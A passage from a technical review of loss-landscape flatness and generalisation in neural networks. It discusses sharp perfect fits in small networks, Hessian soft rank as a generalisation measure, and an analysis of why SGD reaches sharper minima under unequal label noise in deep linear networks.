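With 10 patterns and an output of 20, this expression is about 0.000004. The same network can give the wrong answer almost everywhere between the patterns. With the square loss, by contrast, earlier work on one-input networks showed that every perfect fit to noisy labels is sharp.

Gradient descent can reach such solutions. In one run with 10 patterns, coin-toss labels and 20 hidden units, both the training loss and the largest eigenvalue tended to zero over 100,000 steps. With 80 patterns or more, gradient descent with large steps from random starting weights settled on smoother functions that predicted well. The flat, overconfident solutions still existed, but these runs did not find them.

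Annesi and colleagues used only the square loss, so their three phases may differ under the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. A different measure of curvature might also predict generalisation better. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that a soft rank of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature, reliably estimates the gap between training and test loss as long as the model is not overconfident.

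### Which minimum training selects

Training may not reach the flattest solution, even where that solution is a good one. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) works out where training ends up for deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies by a matrix. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. All the lowest-loss weight settings compute the same function, so they have the same test error, but some are arbitrarily sharper than others.

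Their analysis builds on earlier findings that stochastic gradient descent with a small step size tends to reach minima where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. In this model the fluctuation is proportional to the curvature only if the label noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs. Otherwise, training tends to reach sharper minima. For a two-layer network trained to copy two independent inputs to two outputs, with label noise of standard deviation 1 on one and 10 on the other, their formula gives a Hessian trace 2.3 times the smallest possible. The ratio rises to 18 if the second standard deviation is 100. They observed the same tendency in small nonlinear networks and transformers. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* lists unequal label noise as an exception to the general tendency of stochastic gradient descent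 to find flat minima.

A committee machine has a single output, so its label noise cannot differ in strength between outputs. If the result carries over from linear networks, this mechanism would not push a committee machine towards sharper minima. It would also be absent from the simulations by Annesi and colleagues, which used the full training set at every step and so had no batch noise.
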